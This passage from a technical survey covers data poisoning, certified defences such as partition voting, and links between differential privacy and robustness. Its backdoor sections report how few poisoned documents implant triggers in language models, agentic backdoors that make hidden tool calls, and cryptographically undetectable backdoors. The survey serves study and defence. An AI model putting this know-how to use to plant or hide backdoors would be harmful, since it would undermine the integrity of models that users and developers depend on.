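The learner must first reduce an infinite class to a finite one. It draws about √(v/(4η)) examples at random from one half of the data and keeps one classifier for each way the class can label them. It then chooses among these classifiers using the other half. With v = 10 and η = 0.1%, it draws 50 examples, and the chance that any of them is corrupted is at most 10%. By Sauer's lemma, ln m is at most v times a logarithmic factor, so the total excess error is of order √(vη) up to logarithmic factors.

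### When the attacker can see the random bits

An attacker who can see the learner's random bits knows which 1,001 tosses the learner will count, and can change enough of them to reverse the vote. But every randomised learner has a version that is no easier to attack when the attacker can see its random bits.

Let A be the probability that the original learner answers 1 for the target after training on a given sample. The new version of the learner calculates A, draws a random number r between 0 and 1, and answers 1 if r is at most A. If the correct label is 1, the attacker's best strategy is to make A as small as possible, whatever r is. An attacker who sees r can tell whether this attack will succeed, but can't use r to find a better one.

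This is consistent with the result that deterministic learners fail. Once r is fixed, the learner is deterministic and fails on some coin. But that coin depends on r, and the attacker has to choose the coin before the learner draws r. In the example with 1,001 tosses, r determines the share of heads above which the learner predicts heads. This cutoff is typically about 1.6 percentage points from 50%, so an attacker who can change the share by only 0.1 points can rarely move it across the cutoff.

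### The lethal dose conjecture

The optimal rates apply to the hardest distribution for a class, but some inputs are easier to protect than others. Let n₀ be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner predicts an input's most likely label with a fixed probability, such as 90%. Wang and colleagues conjecture that an attacker can reduce any learner to guessing on that input by adding or removing on the order of N/n₀ examples in a training set of size N. They exclude learners that ignore their data, since poisoning cannot affect them. For example, if a prediction requires 1,000 clean examples, then on the order of 1,000 poisoned examples in a training set of a million should be enough to prevent it.

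The reasoning is a two-point argument. Suppose another distribution has a different correct answer for the input and lies at total variation distance TV from the true distribution. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/TV clean examples to tell the two distributions apart. An attacker can make the two distributions indistinguishable by changing a fraction TV of the data. If 1/TV examples are also enough for the learner, this fraction is of order 1/n₀, as conjectured.

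Wang and colleagues proved matching rates for two simple tasks. In the first, the learner already knows how to sort inputs into k groups and only has to learn which label belongs to each group. This takes on the order of k clean examples, and an attacker needs to poison a fraction of order 1/k of the training data. In the second, the learner must memorise unrelated labels for m inputs, and the same rates hold with m in place of k.

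As further support, they show that for k Gaussian classes, n₀ is at least of order k/Δ and poisoning a fraction of order Δ/k of the training data is enough, where Δ is small if the input is almost equally far from the two nearest class centres. These bounds match only if k/Δ examples are also enough to learn from, and noisy data can require many more.

The coin example shows how large the difference can be. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, a learner needs about 4,100 clean tosses to identify the more common side with 90% probability, so N/n₀ is about 240 for a million tosses. Yet a majority vote over the million tosses withstands 9,000 changes 98% of the time. The gap grows without limit as the coin gets closer to fair, so the conjecture as stated fails for very noisy labels. The majority vote is itself a partition defence with one toss in each part, so the example is not an objection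 to partition defences.

The conjecture has also led to better defences in practice. It suggests looking for models that learn from less data, because the defender can then split the data into more parts. Wang and colleagues did this with *data augmentation*, which trains on altered copies of the images. On CIFAR-10, the models needed half as much data for similar accuracy, and the number of poisoned examples that the vote could withstand roughly doubled. On a set of German traffic signs, that number more than tripled.

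### Attacks on overall accuracy

A certificate against targeted attacks also limits the damage to overall accuracy, but that limit may be much higher than the damage an attacker can actually do. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, object that the lethal dose conjecture treats each test input separately. The attacker may need different poisoned examples for different inputs, and there may be no single set that works against all of them.

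For CIFAR-10, they point out that a vote over 500 models certifies no test predictions when an attacker can change 250 of the 50,000 training images, or 0.5%. The best attack on overall accuracy they knew of poisoned 3% of the data and lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 95% to 81%. This comparison does not show how much a better attack could achieve. The certified figure is also zero partly because of the method, since 250 changes could produce a tie even if all 500 models had agreed.

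How much an attack lowers overall accuracy also depends on the data. In tests on linear classifiers, Suya and colleagues added poisoned examples equal to 3% of the training set. The best attacks raised the error by less than 4 percentage points for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, but by more than 30 points on the Enron spam dataset. Their theory for Gaussian data explains much of this variation. Linear classifiers are harder to poison if the classes are well separated, each class varies little, and the attacker cannot insert very extreme examples.

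### Certified results in 2026

Partition certificates assume that one changed example is enough to control a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) replace this assumption for attackers who can only change labels. They calculate how many labels must be changed to change each model's vote, then find the fewest label changes that would reverse the overall result.

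For example, suppose eight of ten models vote for one label and two for another. An attacker has to flip three votes to force a tie, so the standard certificate guarantees the result against only two changed labels. If flipping any one model's vote takes at least 50 changed labels, the new certificate guarantees the result against 149.

On CIFAR-10, this method with 10 parts certified up to 26.5% more label changes for the median test image than the standard certificate with 1,000 parts. Training 10 models also takes much less computation than training 1,000. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues use looser bounds for finite ones.

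*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends partition voting to networks of linked items, where an attacker may change both labels and links. Each label or link belongs to exactly one part, so changing it can affect only one vote.

Voting can also stop attacks that its certificates do not cover. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports a test in which an attacker manipulated 10% of the preference data used to train a language model with 1 billion parameters, trying to make the model mention a chosen subject. When the subject was "Trump", the attack succeeded 36% of the time against a single model and 1.5% of the time when 20 models trained on separate parts of the data voted on each token. An attacker who controls 10% of the data can reach all 20 parts, so the certificate guarantees nothing at that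 level, and an attack designed to defeat the vote might do better.

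## Backdoors and the number of poisoned examples they need

A model with a *backdoor* has a low error on ordinary inputs but gives an output the attacker chose whenever the input contains a *trigger*, such as a certain phrase or a small mark on an image. The attacks in the previous section each target one prediction, whereas a backdoor lets the attacker control the prediction for any input they can add the trigger to.

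Ordinary testing does not reveal a backdoor. If clean inputs contain the trigger with probability q, the backdoor can raise the error rate on clean inputs by at most q, and q is practically zero for a phrase that only the attacker uses. A model that makes no mistakes on a million clean test inputs may still be wrong on every input that contains the trigger.

### Spare capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) worked out which learning problems allow backdoors. In their model, the attacker takes random examples of one class, adds a trigger that does not change their correct label, relabels them as the other class and puts them in the training data. A spammer, for instance, could put an unusual character into spam messages and label them "not spam". The learner outputs any classifier in its hypothesis class that makes no training errors. The attack succeeds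 if this classifier gives the attacker's label to nearly all new inputs with the trigger, however many clean examples the learner has.

The *memorisation capacity* is the largest k for which there are k separate sets of inputs that the class can label in all 2^k ways, with one label per set, while agreeing with the correct classifier on clean data with probability 1. It is at most the VC dimension v, because one point from each set gives k points that the class can label in every way. Manoj and Blum proved that a backdoor is possible exactly when this capacity is at least 1, counting only sets that the permitted triggers can produce. With a capacity of k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once.

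If the capacity is at least 1, some classifier fits both the clean and the poisoned examples, so the learner's classifier makes no errors on either group. The poisoned examples are independent draws from the distribution of triggered inputs, so the ordinary sample complexity theorem applies to them separately. On the order of (v + log(1/δ))/γ poisoned examples are enough for the classifier to give the attacker's label to all but a fraction γ of new triggered inputs, regardless of the number of clean examples. If the capacity is zero, a classifier that gives triggered inputs the attacker's label must also be wrong about some clean inputs, and enough clean data will rule it out.

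### A linear classifier with an unused input

Suppose one corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every clean image. A linear classifier's weight on this pixel then has no effect on the scores of clean images. If those scores lie between −10 and 10 and the trigger sets the pixel to 1, a weight of 11 makes the score of every triggered image positive.

Suppose the learner has already fixed the other weights. It then needs a corner weight large enough to make the scores of all m poisoned images positive. The backdoor can fail on a new triggered image only if that image's original score is lower than those of all m poisoned images, which happens with probability at most 1/(m + 1). With 99 poisoned images, the backdoor works at least 99% of the time on average, however many clean images there are.

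More generally, if the clean data occupy only s of the d dimensions, the memorisation capacity is at least d − s. Manoj and Blum show that if d is large enough compared with s and the classes are well separated, a random direction works as a trigger with high probability, so the attacker does not need to know which directions are unused.

Some problems have no spare capacity. Suppose the clean data fill a solid region around the origin, triggered inputs have to stay inside it, and the class contains only linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. Any two of these classifiers with different boundaries disagree on a wedge of the region that has positive probability, so no backdoor is possible. A richer class can have spare capacity even if the data fill the whole space. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the correct label switches 4 times along this interval,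 and the class allows 10 switches. The six spare switches, two per point, are enough to give any labels to three isolated points.

Manoj and Blum also proposed a defence for a learner that knows which triggers are possible. The learner treats the triggers as an evasion attack and minimises the robust error on the training data. A classifier that ignores triggers is wrong on every poisoned example, so if there are many of them, the robust training error stays high and the learner can reject the data as corrupted. If the error is low, the classifier resists the triggers. Manoj and Blum proved that, for corruption rates up to one sixth, removing enough of the poisoned examples is statistically about as hard as learning a classifier that resists triggers. A learner is unlikely to know the possible triggers for text, where any phrase could be one.

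### When one example is enough

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in linear classifiers, linear regression and ReLU networks. The attacker needs to know the size of the training set, a bound on the length of clean inputs, and details of the model and the training method, but none of the clean examples. The poisoned example also has to point in a direction nearly perpendicular to the clean inputs, as a random direction usually is in high dimensions. If the clean data do not vary in that direction, the poisoned linear model makes the same predictions on clean inputs as an unpoisoned one.

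The single poisoned example has to outweigh the combined influence of all n clean ones, so the proof requires its length to grow in proportion to n. With 10,000 clean inputs whose cosine similarity to the chosen direction is at most 0.1, the poisoned example must be about 1,000 times as long as the longest clean input. A simple check of input lengths would find it. Peinemann and colleagues explicitly do not address detection, but much shorter examples were enough in their experiments on real datasets.

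### Experiments on language models

For a large language model, v is far too large for Manoj and Blum's formula to give a useful number of poisoned examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured the number directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The amount of clean text grew with the model, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They repeated every combination with three random seeds.

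The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it during training, without first turning the model into a chatbot. They used *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable text is, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

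Further experiments with a 6.9-billion-parameter model used a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even as the poisoned share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. The attack needed more examples when many of them fell into the same training step. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

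The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned existing chat models. For one of these, Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a formula in which the required number of poisoned examples grows only like log log n, where n is the dataset size. By this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises that number by about three. They caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

Clean training after the last poisoned example weakens a backdoor. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly during further clean pretraining, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. In the fine-tuning experiments, training on 100,000 further clean examples reduced the success rate to almost zero. Training against the specific behaviour works faster. For GPT-3.5, 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the success rate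 of the language-switching backdoor to below 30%. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the full training of a commercial chatbot.

### How far the result generalises

Later experiments support counting poisoned examples rather than measuring their share of the data, but the number needed varies widely. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to test backdoors that make hidden calls to software tools. The poisoned share did not predict success. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

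Larger models may need fewer examples. When adapters were fine-tuned on five poisoned examples in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the average success rate was 96% on a 7-billion-parameter model and 25% on a 1.5-billion-parameter one. This complicates the main result of Souly and colleagues, because their larger models may have learned from fewer examples, which could have offset the dilution from larger datasets. However, they also varied the amount of clean text fourfold while keeping the model the same, at the two smaller sizes, and these runs suggest that dilution alone has little effect.

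Not every behaviour can be implanted with 250 poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that, in models with up to 4 billion parameters, 250 documents never produced a more complex behaviour that lasted through later clean training. In one run, 2,500 documents produced it on only 1.4% of prompts.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, propose a theoretical explanation. They consider two Gaussian classes and a trigger that shifts an input by a distance *a* in a fixed direction. If an attacker poisons a fraction η of one class, a linear model's weights tilt in the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to η*a*. A triggered input lies a distance *a* further along that direction, so its score changes by order η*a*². To keep this effect constant as η shrinks, the attacker must increase *a*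 in proportion to η^(−1/2).

Adding a squared term aligned with the trigger gives a simple stand-in for a network that learns its own features. Training gives this term a coefficient of order ηa², and a triggered input multiplies it by another a². The effect is now of order ηa⁴, so a only has to grow like η^(−1/4). Clean accuracy changes only by order η² in both cases.

From the smallest to the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned fraction of the data fell by a factor of 22. By these formulas, the trigger would have to become 4.7 times stronger for the linear model and 2.2 times stronger for the other, but in the experiments its strength stayed the same. For a trigger of fixed strength, both formulas require a fixed fraction of poisoned data, so the theory does not explain why a constant number of poisoned examples is enough, although it does show why networks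 that learn features are easier to attack. The clean data in this theory vary in every direction, including the trigger's, so additional clean examples always counteract the poison.

### Reconciling a constant count with bounds in fractions

The bounds in the two previous sections depend on the corrupted fraction, which shrinks towards zero if the number of poisoned examples stays constant while the dataset grows. The explanation that follows fits the theorems and experiments, but nobody has proved it for neural networks.

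Bounds on overall accuracy concern the error on clean inputs. When 0.00016% of the data is corrupted, a classifier that minimises training error can lose at most about 0.0003 percentage points of clean accuracy, given enough data. A backdoor does not need to reduce clean accuracy at all. The damage to clean performance also depends on the poisoned fraction in language models, where Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the increase in perplexity on clean text approximately follows a power of that fraction.

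The better guarantees against targeted attacks apply to specially designed learners, such as those that train models on separate parts of the data and take a vote. The lethal dose conjecture likewise suggests that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs grows with the dataset only against the best possible defence. Developers normally train one model on all the data, which offers no such protection.

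For ordinary training, the relevant fraction is probably the share of examples containing the trigger that are poisoned. If only the attacker uses the trigger, this share is 100% no matter how much clean data is added. The poisoned examples then form a small, separate learning problem, as in the corner-pixel example, and the number needed depends on how hard the behaviour is to learn.

This reasoning implies that the number of poisoned examples needed should grow if the trigger also occurs in clean data. If one clean document in a million contains the trigger, a billion clean documents include 1,000 that pair it with normal behaviour, far more than 250 poisoned ones. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026) reports one test on a model of DNA sequences in which a trigger common in the clean data failed, while rarer ones worked. Even with a rare trigger, later training on clean data can weaken the backdoor,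 so the number needed may not stay constant for datasets much larger than those tested.

Some older guarantees of an attack's success also depend on the fraction of data that is poisoned, because they derive the error on triggered inputs from an average over all the data. If 0.1% of the data is poisoned and the model is wrong on 0.1% of all the data, it could be wrong on every poisoned example, so the attack's success is not guaranteed. Peinemann and colleagues point out that these bounds become impractical for a single poisoned example. The attack may still work in that case, because the limitation is in the proof.

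### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker who controls the whole training process can hide a backdoor much better than one who only adds data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient test can detect the backdoor by querying the model. For some training methods, even a tester who sees all the weights and the training data cannot feasibly detect it.

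Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a stronger result for a class of deep networks. The distributions of honestly trained and backdoored models, including all their weights, are close in total variation distance. By the bound from the first section, even a test with unlimited computing power can distinguish them only a little better than chance. The backdoor's secret lets the trainer change any input substantially while barely changing the output. Honestly trained models also have such pairs of inputs, but nobody without the secret can find them efficiently.

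These results do not extend to the attacker considered in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), who can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If 1,000 labelled examples are enough to teach a model which inputs are triggers, a defender with 1,000 such examples from the same distribution can run the same training procedure and learn the rule equally well. The attacker cannot use this method to teach the model a rule that is too hard for any efficient learner. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

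Kaneko's theorem concerns reconstructing the rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The defender must already have a representative set of triggered inputs, for example from an investigation after an attack, and these are harder to collect when the trigger is rare.

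## How privacy and resistance to poisoning imply each other

Differential privacy limits how much an algorithm's output can depend on one record. A defence against poisoning must limit how much the output can depend on the several records an attacker controls. Each property can be converted into the other, with some loss. This relationship does not extend to defences against evasion, some of which make privacy worse.

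### From one changed record to many

Suppose an algorithm is differentially private with parameter ε and δ = 0, and an attacker changes k records. We can turn the clean dataset into the poisoned one by changing one record at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of any event by at most e^ε, so all k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε). This property is called *group privacy*.

For a Gaussian guarantee, changing k records can move the published statistic k times as far as changing one, so μ becomes kμ. Repeated releases increase μ more slowly. If μ = 0.1, changing a hundred records raises it to 10, while a hundred releases raise it only to 1.

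Group privacy gives a certificate against poisoning. Suppose a differentially private learner with ε = 0.1 chooses between labels A and B, and when trained on clean data it labels a test input A with probability 0.9. After an attacker changes k training records, the probability of A is at least 0.9·e^(−0.1k), and the probability of B is at most 0.1·e^(0.1k). The lower bound for A exceeds the upper bound for B for k up to 10, so A remains the more likely label. At k = 10, the bounds are 0.33 and 0.27.

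This comparison gives a weaker guarantee than necessary because it ignores that the two probabilities add up to 1. If B has a probability of at most 0.27, A has at least 0.73. A remains more likely than B as long as B's upper bound, 0.1·e^(0.1k), is below one half, which holds up to k = 16. The full trade-off function gives the same result because it accounts for both error rates.

The certificate applies to the label that most training runs would produce, so the defender has to train many models. If 66 independent runs all predict A, the probability of A is at least 0.9 with 99.9% confidence. Publishing all 66 models could raise the total ε from 0.1 to 6.6, so a defender who also wants privacy has to use a much smaller ε for each model. A defender who trains only one model has a weaker guarantee, since 16 changed records might raise its chance of predicting B from 10% to 49.5%.

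Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) proved a similar bound in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*. It applies to any attacker who wants to minimise a non-negative loss, such as the squared distance between the trained model and a model the attacker prefers. The attacker may know all the data and the learning algorithm, but not the random noise. Changing k records can reduce the expected loss by a factor of at most e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, an attacker needs to change at least 24 records to reduce it to a tenth. The attacks tested in the paper reduced the loss by less than the bound allows.

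These guarantees weaken quickly as k grows. In the experiments of the previous section, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. VaultGemma's ε of 2 per sequence becomes an ε of at least 500 for that many documents, which provides no protection. A learner would need an ε of about 0.006 to certify a 90% prediction against 250 changed records by group privacy.

### Withstanding a fixed fraction of corruption

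For a fixed ε, the certificate covers on the order of 1/ε records, however large the dataset is. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, worked out when a private algorithm can withstand corruption of a fixed fraction of its data. If the algorithm fails with probability β on the clean data, it fails with probability at most e^(kε)(β + kδ) after k records are changed.

With 100,000 records, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an attacker who corrupts 1% of the data can multiply the failure probability by e^100, so the algorithm is safe only if it almost never fails on clean data. Running it repeatedly is the usual way to make failures rarer, but each run weakens the privacy guarantee. Some private methods avoid this problem, including the best ones for estimating a mean in d dimensions. The number of records they need grows with d + log(1/β), where β is the failure probability, so reducing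 β to e^(−d) at most roughly doubles the number of records needed.

The term δ must also be extremely small. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a typical choice, group privacy gives no guarantee once 116 records have changed, even if β is zero.

The same theorem turns limits on robust algorithms into limits on private ones. Testing whether normally distributed data in d dimensions have a given covariance matrix takes on the order of d examples without privacy or corruption. It takes on the order of d² if a constant fraction of the examples may be corrupted, so a private test with a small enough failure probability also needs on the order of d². Georgiev and Hopkins also show that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, fast private algorithms for some learning problems cannot achieve failure probabilities as low as slow ones can.

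### Why a robust estimator is not yet private

The median of an odd number of salaries hardly changes when a few are corrupted, but publishing it discloses one person's exact salary. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons why robustness does not directly provide privacy. A robust estimator only has to work on data from a well-behaved distribution, while privacy must hold for every dataset. Privacy also has to hide ordinary records, not just outliers.

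Iverson and colleagues point out a further gap. Robustness limits the distance between the estimate and the truth, not the distance between the estimates from two similar datasets. An estimator that is always within 1/√n of the truth could still move by 2/√n when one record changes. The median of normally distributed data happens to move much less, typically by only about 1/n.

### Turning a robust estimator into a private one

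Two groups independently found a general conversion, Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, and Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*. It works as follows:

1. Give every possible output t a score, the smallest number of records that would have to change for the robust estimator to return t, or a value very close to it.
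2. Pick an output at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε·score/2).

Changing one record changes every score by at most 1, so the method is a case of the exponential mechanism and satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0. If the data violate the robust estimator's assumptions, accuracy may fall, but the privacy guarantee still holds.

Suppose we want the median of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Near the centre there are about 4,000 draws per unit. Each changed record can move the median past one draw, so moving it by 0.001 takes about four changes. With ε = 1, the probability of returning a value falls by a factor of e for every two changes needed to move the median there, so the private answer is typically about 0.0005 from the sample median. The sample median's own sampling error is about 0.0125, which is 25 times as large.

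In d dimensions, an output far from the truth has a high score and so a very low probability, but there are many more such outputs. If all outputs lie within distance R of the origin, the distant ones can fill a region about (R/γ)^d times as large as the region within γ of the robust estimate. Asi and colleagues show that the low probability outweighs the large volume if the robust estimator has error at most γ when a fraction

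η ≥ 2(d·ln(R/γ + 1) + ln(1/β))/(nε)

of the data is corrupted. If the estimator meets this condition with probability 1 − β, the private version has error at most 4γ with probability at least 1 − 2β.

### The cost for estimating a mean

For normally distributed data with standard deviation 1 in every direction, Hopkins and colleagues find that the conversion estimates the mean to within a total distance γ from on the order of

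d/γ² + d/(γε) + d·log R/ε

records, for a fixed failure probability. The first term is the number needed without privacy. The second arises because a robust estimator can keep its error to order γ when a fraction γ of the data is corrupted. The third is the cost of finding the rough location of the mean within the permitted range.

With d = 1,000, γ = 0.1 and R = 1,000, and ignoring constants, the three terms are 100,000, 10,000 and 6,900 when ε = 1, so privacy adds little to the sample size. When ε = 0.01, the last two terms rise to 1,000,000 and 690,000, and privacy accounts for most of the sample size.

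Group privacy explains why the range matters. Any two datasets of n records differ in at most n places, so an output region that is likely for one dataset must have probability at least about e^(−nε) for every other. The mean might lie in any of on the order of (R/γ)^d separate regions, and for any one dataset their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. So n must be at least of order d·log(R/γ)/ε, and estimation over an unlimited range is impossible when δ = 0.

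If the learner knows only that the variance is bounded, the robust error is of order √η instead of η, as an earlier section showed. To keep the error at γ, the corrupted fraction η can then be only about γ². The second term becomes d/(γ²ε), which in the example with ε = 1 is 100,000 instead of 10,000.

Asi and colleagues prove that the conversion is as good as possible for estimating a single number. Under mild conditions, the lowest error of any private estimator with parameter ε matches, up to a constant factor, the lowest error achievable against an attacker who corrupts a fraction of order log n/(nε) of the data. The failure probabilities in the two problems differ slightly. In d dimensions, their argument leaves a gap of up to a factor of about d.

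### When the conversion loses accuracy or speed

The volume argument can be too pessimistic. When error is measured by the largest error in any coordinate, the standard analysis gives a term of d/(γε). Hopkins and colleagues show that a suitable robust estimator's possible outputs fill a much smaller region than this analysis assumes. Accounting for the smaller region reduces the term to order d^(2/3)/(γε^(2/3)) + √d/(γε), up to logarithms.

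Allowing a positive δ removes the dependence on R and replaces the last term of the formula for the mean with log(1/δ)/ε. But the robust estimator must then be stable on every dataset it accepts, not just on typical samples. The private algorithm first runs a randomized test of whether the data are far from every dataset on which the estimator is unstable, and returns no estimate if the test fails. Many standard estimators need only small adjustments to meet the stability condition.

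The larger problem is computing the scores, since finding the smallest number of changes means searching over all modified datasets. The general conversion therefore takes exponential time even if the robust estimator is fast. Hopkins and colleagues avoid this search for some estimators based on the *sum-of-squares* method, which replaces a hard search with a series of convex optimisation problems. Their work gave the first polynomial-time private algorithms for learning a high-dimensional normal distribution from a nearly optimal number of records. These algorithms also tolerate a constant fraction of corrupted records.

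For other tasks, fast private algorithms may always be less accurate than slow ones. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* studies how closely a private algorithm can approximate the sample's own average. With unlimited time, the privacy error is of order d/(εn). The polynomial-time algorithm adds a term of order d^(3/4)/(ε^(1/2)·n^(3/4)), and evidence suggests that no fast algorithm with a very small failure probability can avoid it. With d = 1,000, a million records and ε = 1, the privacy error is about 0.001 with unlimited time and 0.007 in polynomial time, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both are well below the sampling error of 0.03, so the difference matters mainly to someone who needs the average of this particular sample.

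### One certificate for training data and test input

Randomized smoothing and differential privacy lead to the same optimisation problem. In both, a random mechanism processes data, and the trade-off function limits how far the probability p of an answer can fall when the data change. In smoothing the data are a test input, to which the mechanism adds noise, and in private training they are the training set. Training with μ-Gaussian differential privacy therefore certifies a two-class prediction against fewer than Φ⁻¹(p)/μ changed records, just as smoothing with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ certifies one against moving the input by less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

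A backdoor attack changes both the training set and the test input, and separate certificates for each change do not rule out an attack that combines them. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, published in May 2026, covers both changes together by treating training and prediction as two randomized mechanisms applied in turn and calculating their combined privacy loss.

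The calculation is simple if both guarantees are Gaussian. Suppose each training record can shift the training output by μ = 0.2 standard deviations, the noise on the test input has σ = 0.5, and the leading label has probability 99%. Ten poisoned records can then shift the training output by 2 standard deviations, and changing the test input by a length r shifts the noisy input by r/σ standard deviations. The two shifts are perpendicular, so their combined length is √(2² + (r/σ)²). The prediction is safe while this is below Φ⁻¹(0.99), or 2.33, which allows r up to 0.59. Without poisoning, the limit would be 1.16.

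Most training procedures do not have an exactly Gaussian trade-off function. The framework therefore uses the *privacy profile*, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. The framework can combine the profiles of different mechanisms numerically and convert the result back into a trade-off function. For private gradient descent, it analyses each mix of added and removed records, such as seven additions and three removals, separately. This gives stronger certificates than a single bound for any ten changes.

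The framework also covers partition defences. If a procedure picks one of N separately trained models at random, an attacker who adds or removes k records affects the chosen model with probability at most k/N. With N = 100, σ = 0.5 and a leading label probability of 95%, the certified distance for the test input is 0.82 without poisoning and 0.73 with ten poisoned records.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new analysis certified more predictions of privately trained models against poisoning than earlier analyses based on Rényi differential privacy. The experiments also certified predictions against combined attacks on both datasets, using either private gradient descent or a partition into 100 or more parts. One MNIST test covered small alterations to a limited number of training images together with a test-time change of length 0.2, so its certificate covers only triggers much fainter than a single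 pixel turned from black to white.

The method takes a lot of computation because the defender has to train many models to estimate the probability of each label. Certifying against ten added or removed records takes 11 separate calculations, and larger attacks take more. Training for longer weakens the certificates, and the noise lowers accuracy.

### How robust training can expose training data

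The theorems so far concern stability when training records change. Adversarial training instead makes predictions stable when the test input changes, and it does not limit the influence of a single training record. It can increase that influence, because it trains the model to keep its predictions constant around every training input.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Schmidt and colleagues, a robustly trained network withstood attacks on all its training images but on only 47% of test images. Someone could therefore attack an image and guess that it was in the training set if the network still classifies it correctly. This guess would be right for every training image and 53% of other images, or 76.5% of the time if half the images come from the training set. Without the attack, it would be right only 56.5% of the time, because the network classifies 87% of unaltered test images correctly.

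Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms*, refined this idea by estimating how far an input lies from the nearest point where the prediction changes. This distance tends to be larger for training inputs, and their attack used it to identify members of an image dataset with up to 90% accuracy.

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested six defences against evasion, three of which come with proofs of robustness, and found that all six made membership inference easier. Compared with its level against an undefended model, the attacker's advantage was up to 4.5 times as large on a set of face photographs, 2 times on Fashion-MNIST and 3.5 times on CIFAR-10.

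The opposite effect is also possible. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, compared the average training and test losses of linear classifiers for two Gaussian classes. Robust training widens the gap between the two losses when r is smaller than the coordinates of the class centres and there are enough examples, but narrows it when r is twice as large as those coordinates.

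If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to r, a robust learner should ignore any coordinate whose estimated mean is smaller than r, because the attacker can cancel it. When r is somewhat below the true mean, many estimates fall close to r, and one example can decide whether the learner uses a coordinate. When r is far above the true mean, the learner ignores nearly every coordinate and so retains little about its examples. This is of little use as a defence, however, because changes that large can turn a typical input of one class into a typical input of the other.

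Hayes also found a more realistic case on CIFAR-10. With 200 to 500 training images, networks trained to resist changes of 8/255 leaked less than ordinary ones. As the training set grew, leakage fell faster for ordinary networks, and on the full dataset the robust ones leaked more. These tests used a single loss cutoff for all images, so they are a poor measure of leakage for the most exposed ones.

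### Poisoning that reveals other people's records

A poisoner can also try to make a model leak more about somebody else. Suppose a model labels an input by a majority vote of similar training records, with ties going to label 0. If 50 other records similar to a target's all have label 1, the target's own record doesn't affect the answer. An attacker can tie the vote among the other records by adding 50 similar records with label 0. If the target's record has label 1, the model now outputs 1 when that record is in the data and 0 when it isn't.

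Low leakage on natural data therefore does not guarantee low leakage on poisoned data. Privacy audits that insert unusual test records, such as those in *Adversary Instantiation* (2021), measure leakage about those records, so they miss this effect. An attacker who controls the training program can do more than one who only poisons the data. Yeom and colleagues built a malicious training algorithm whose models reveal exactly who was in the training data while losing very little accuracy.

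Differential privacy limits the damage from poisoned records because it holds for every dataset, including one where the attacker wrote every record except the target's. In the example with the tied vote, an exponential mechanism with ε = 1 outputs 1 with probability 62% if the target's record is present and 50% if it is absent. The attacker can create the tie but learns little from a single output. The guarantee holds only if the training program implements the mechanism correctly, so it offers no protection against the malicious algorithm.
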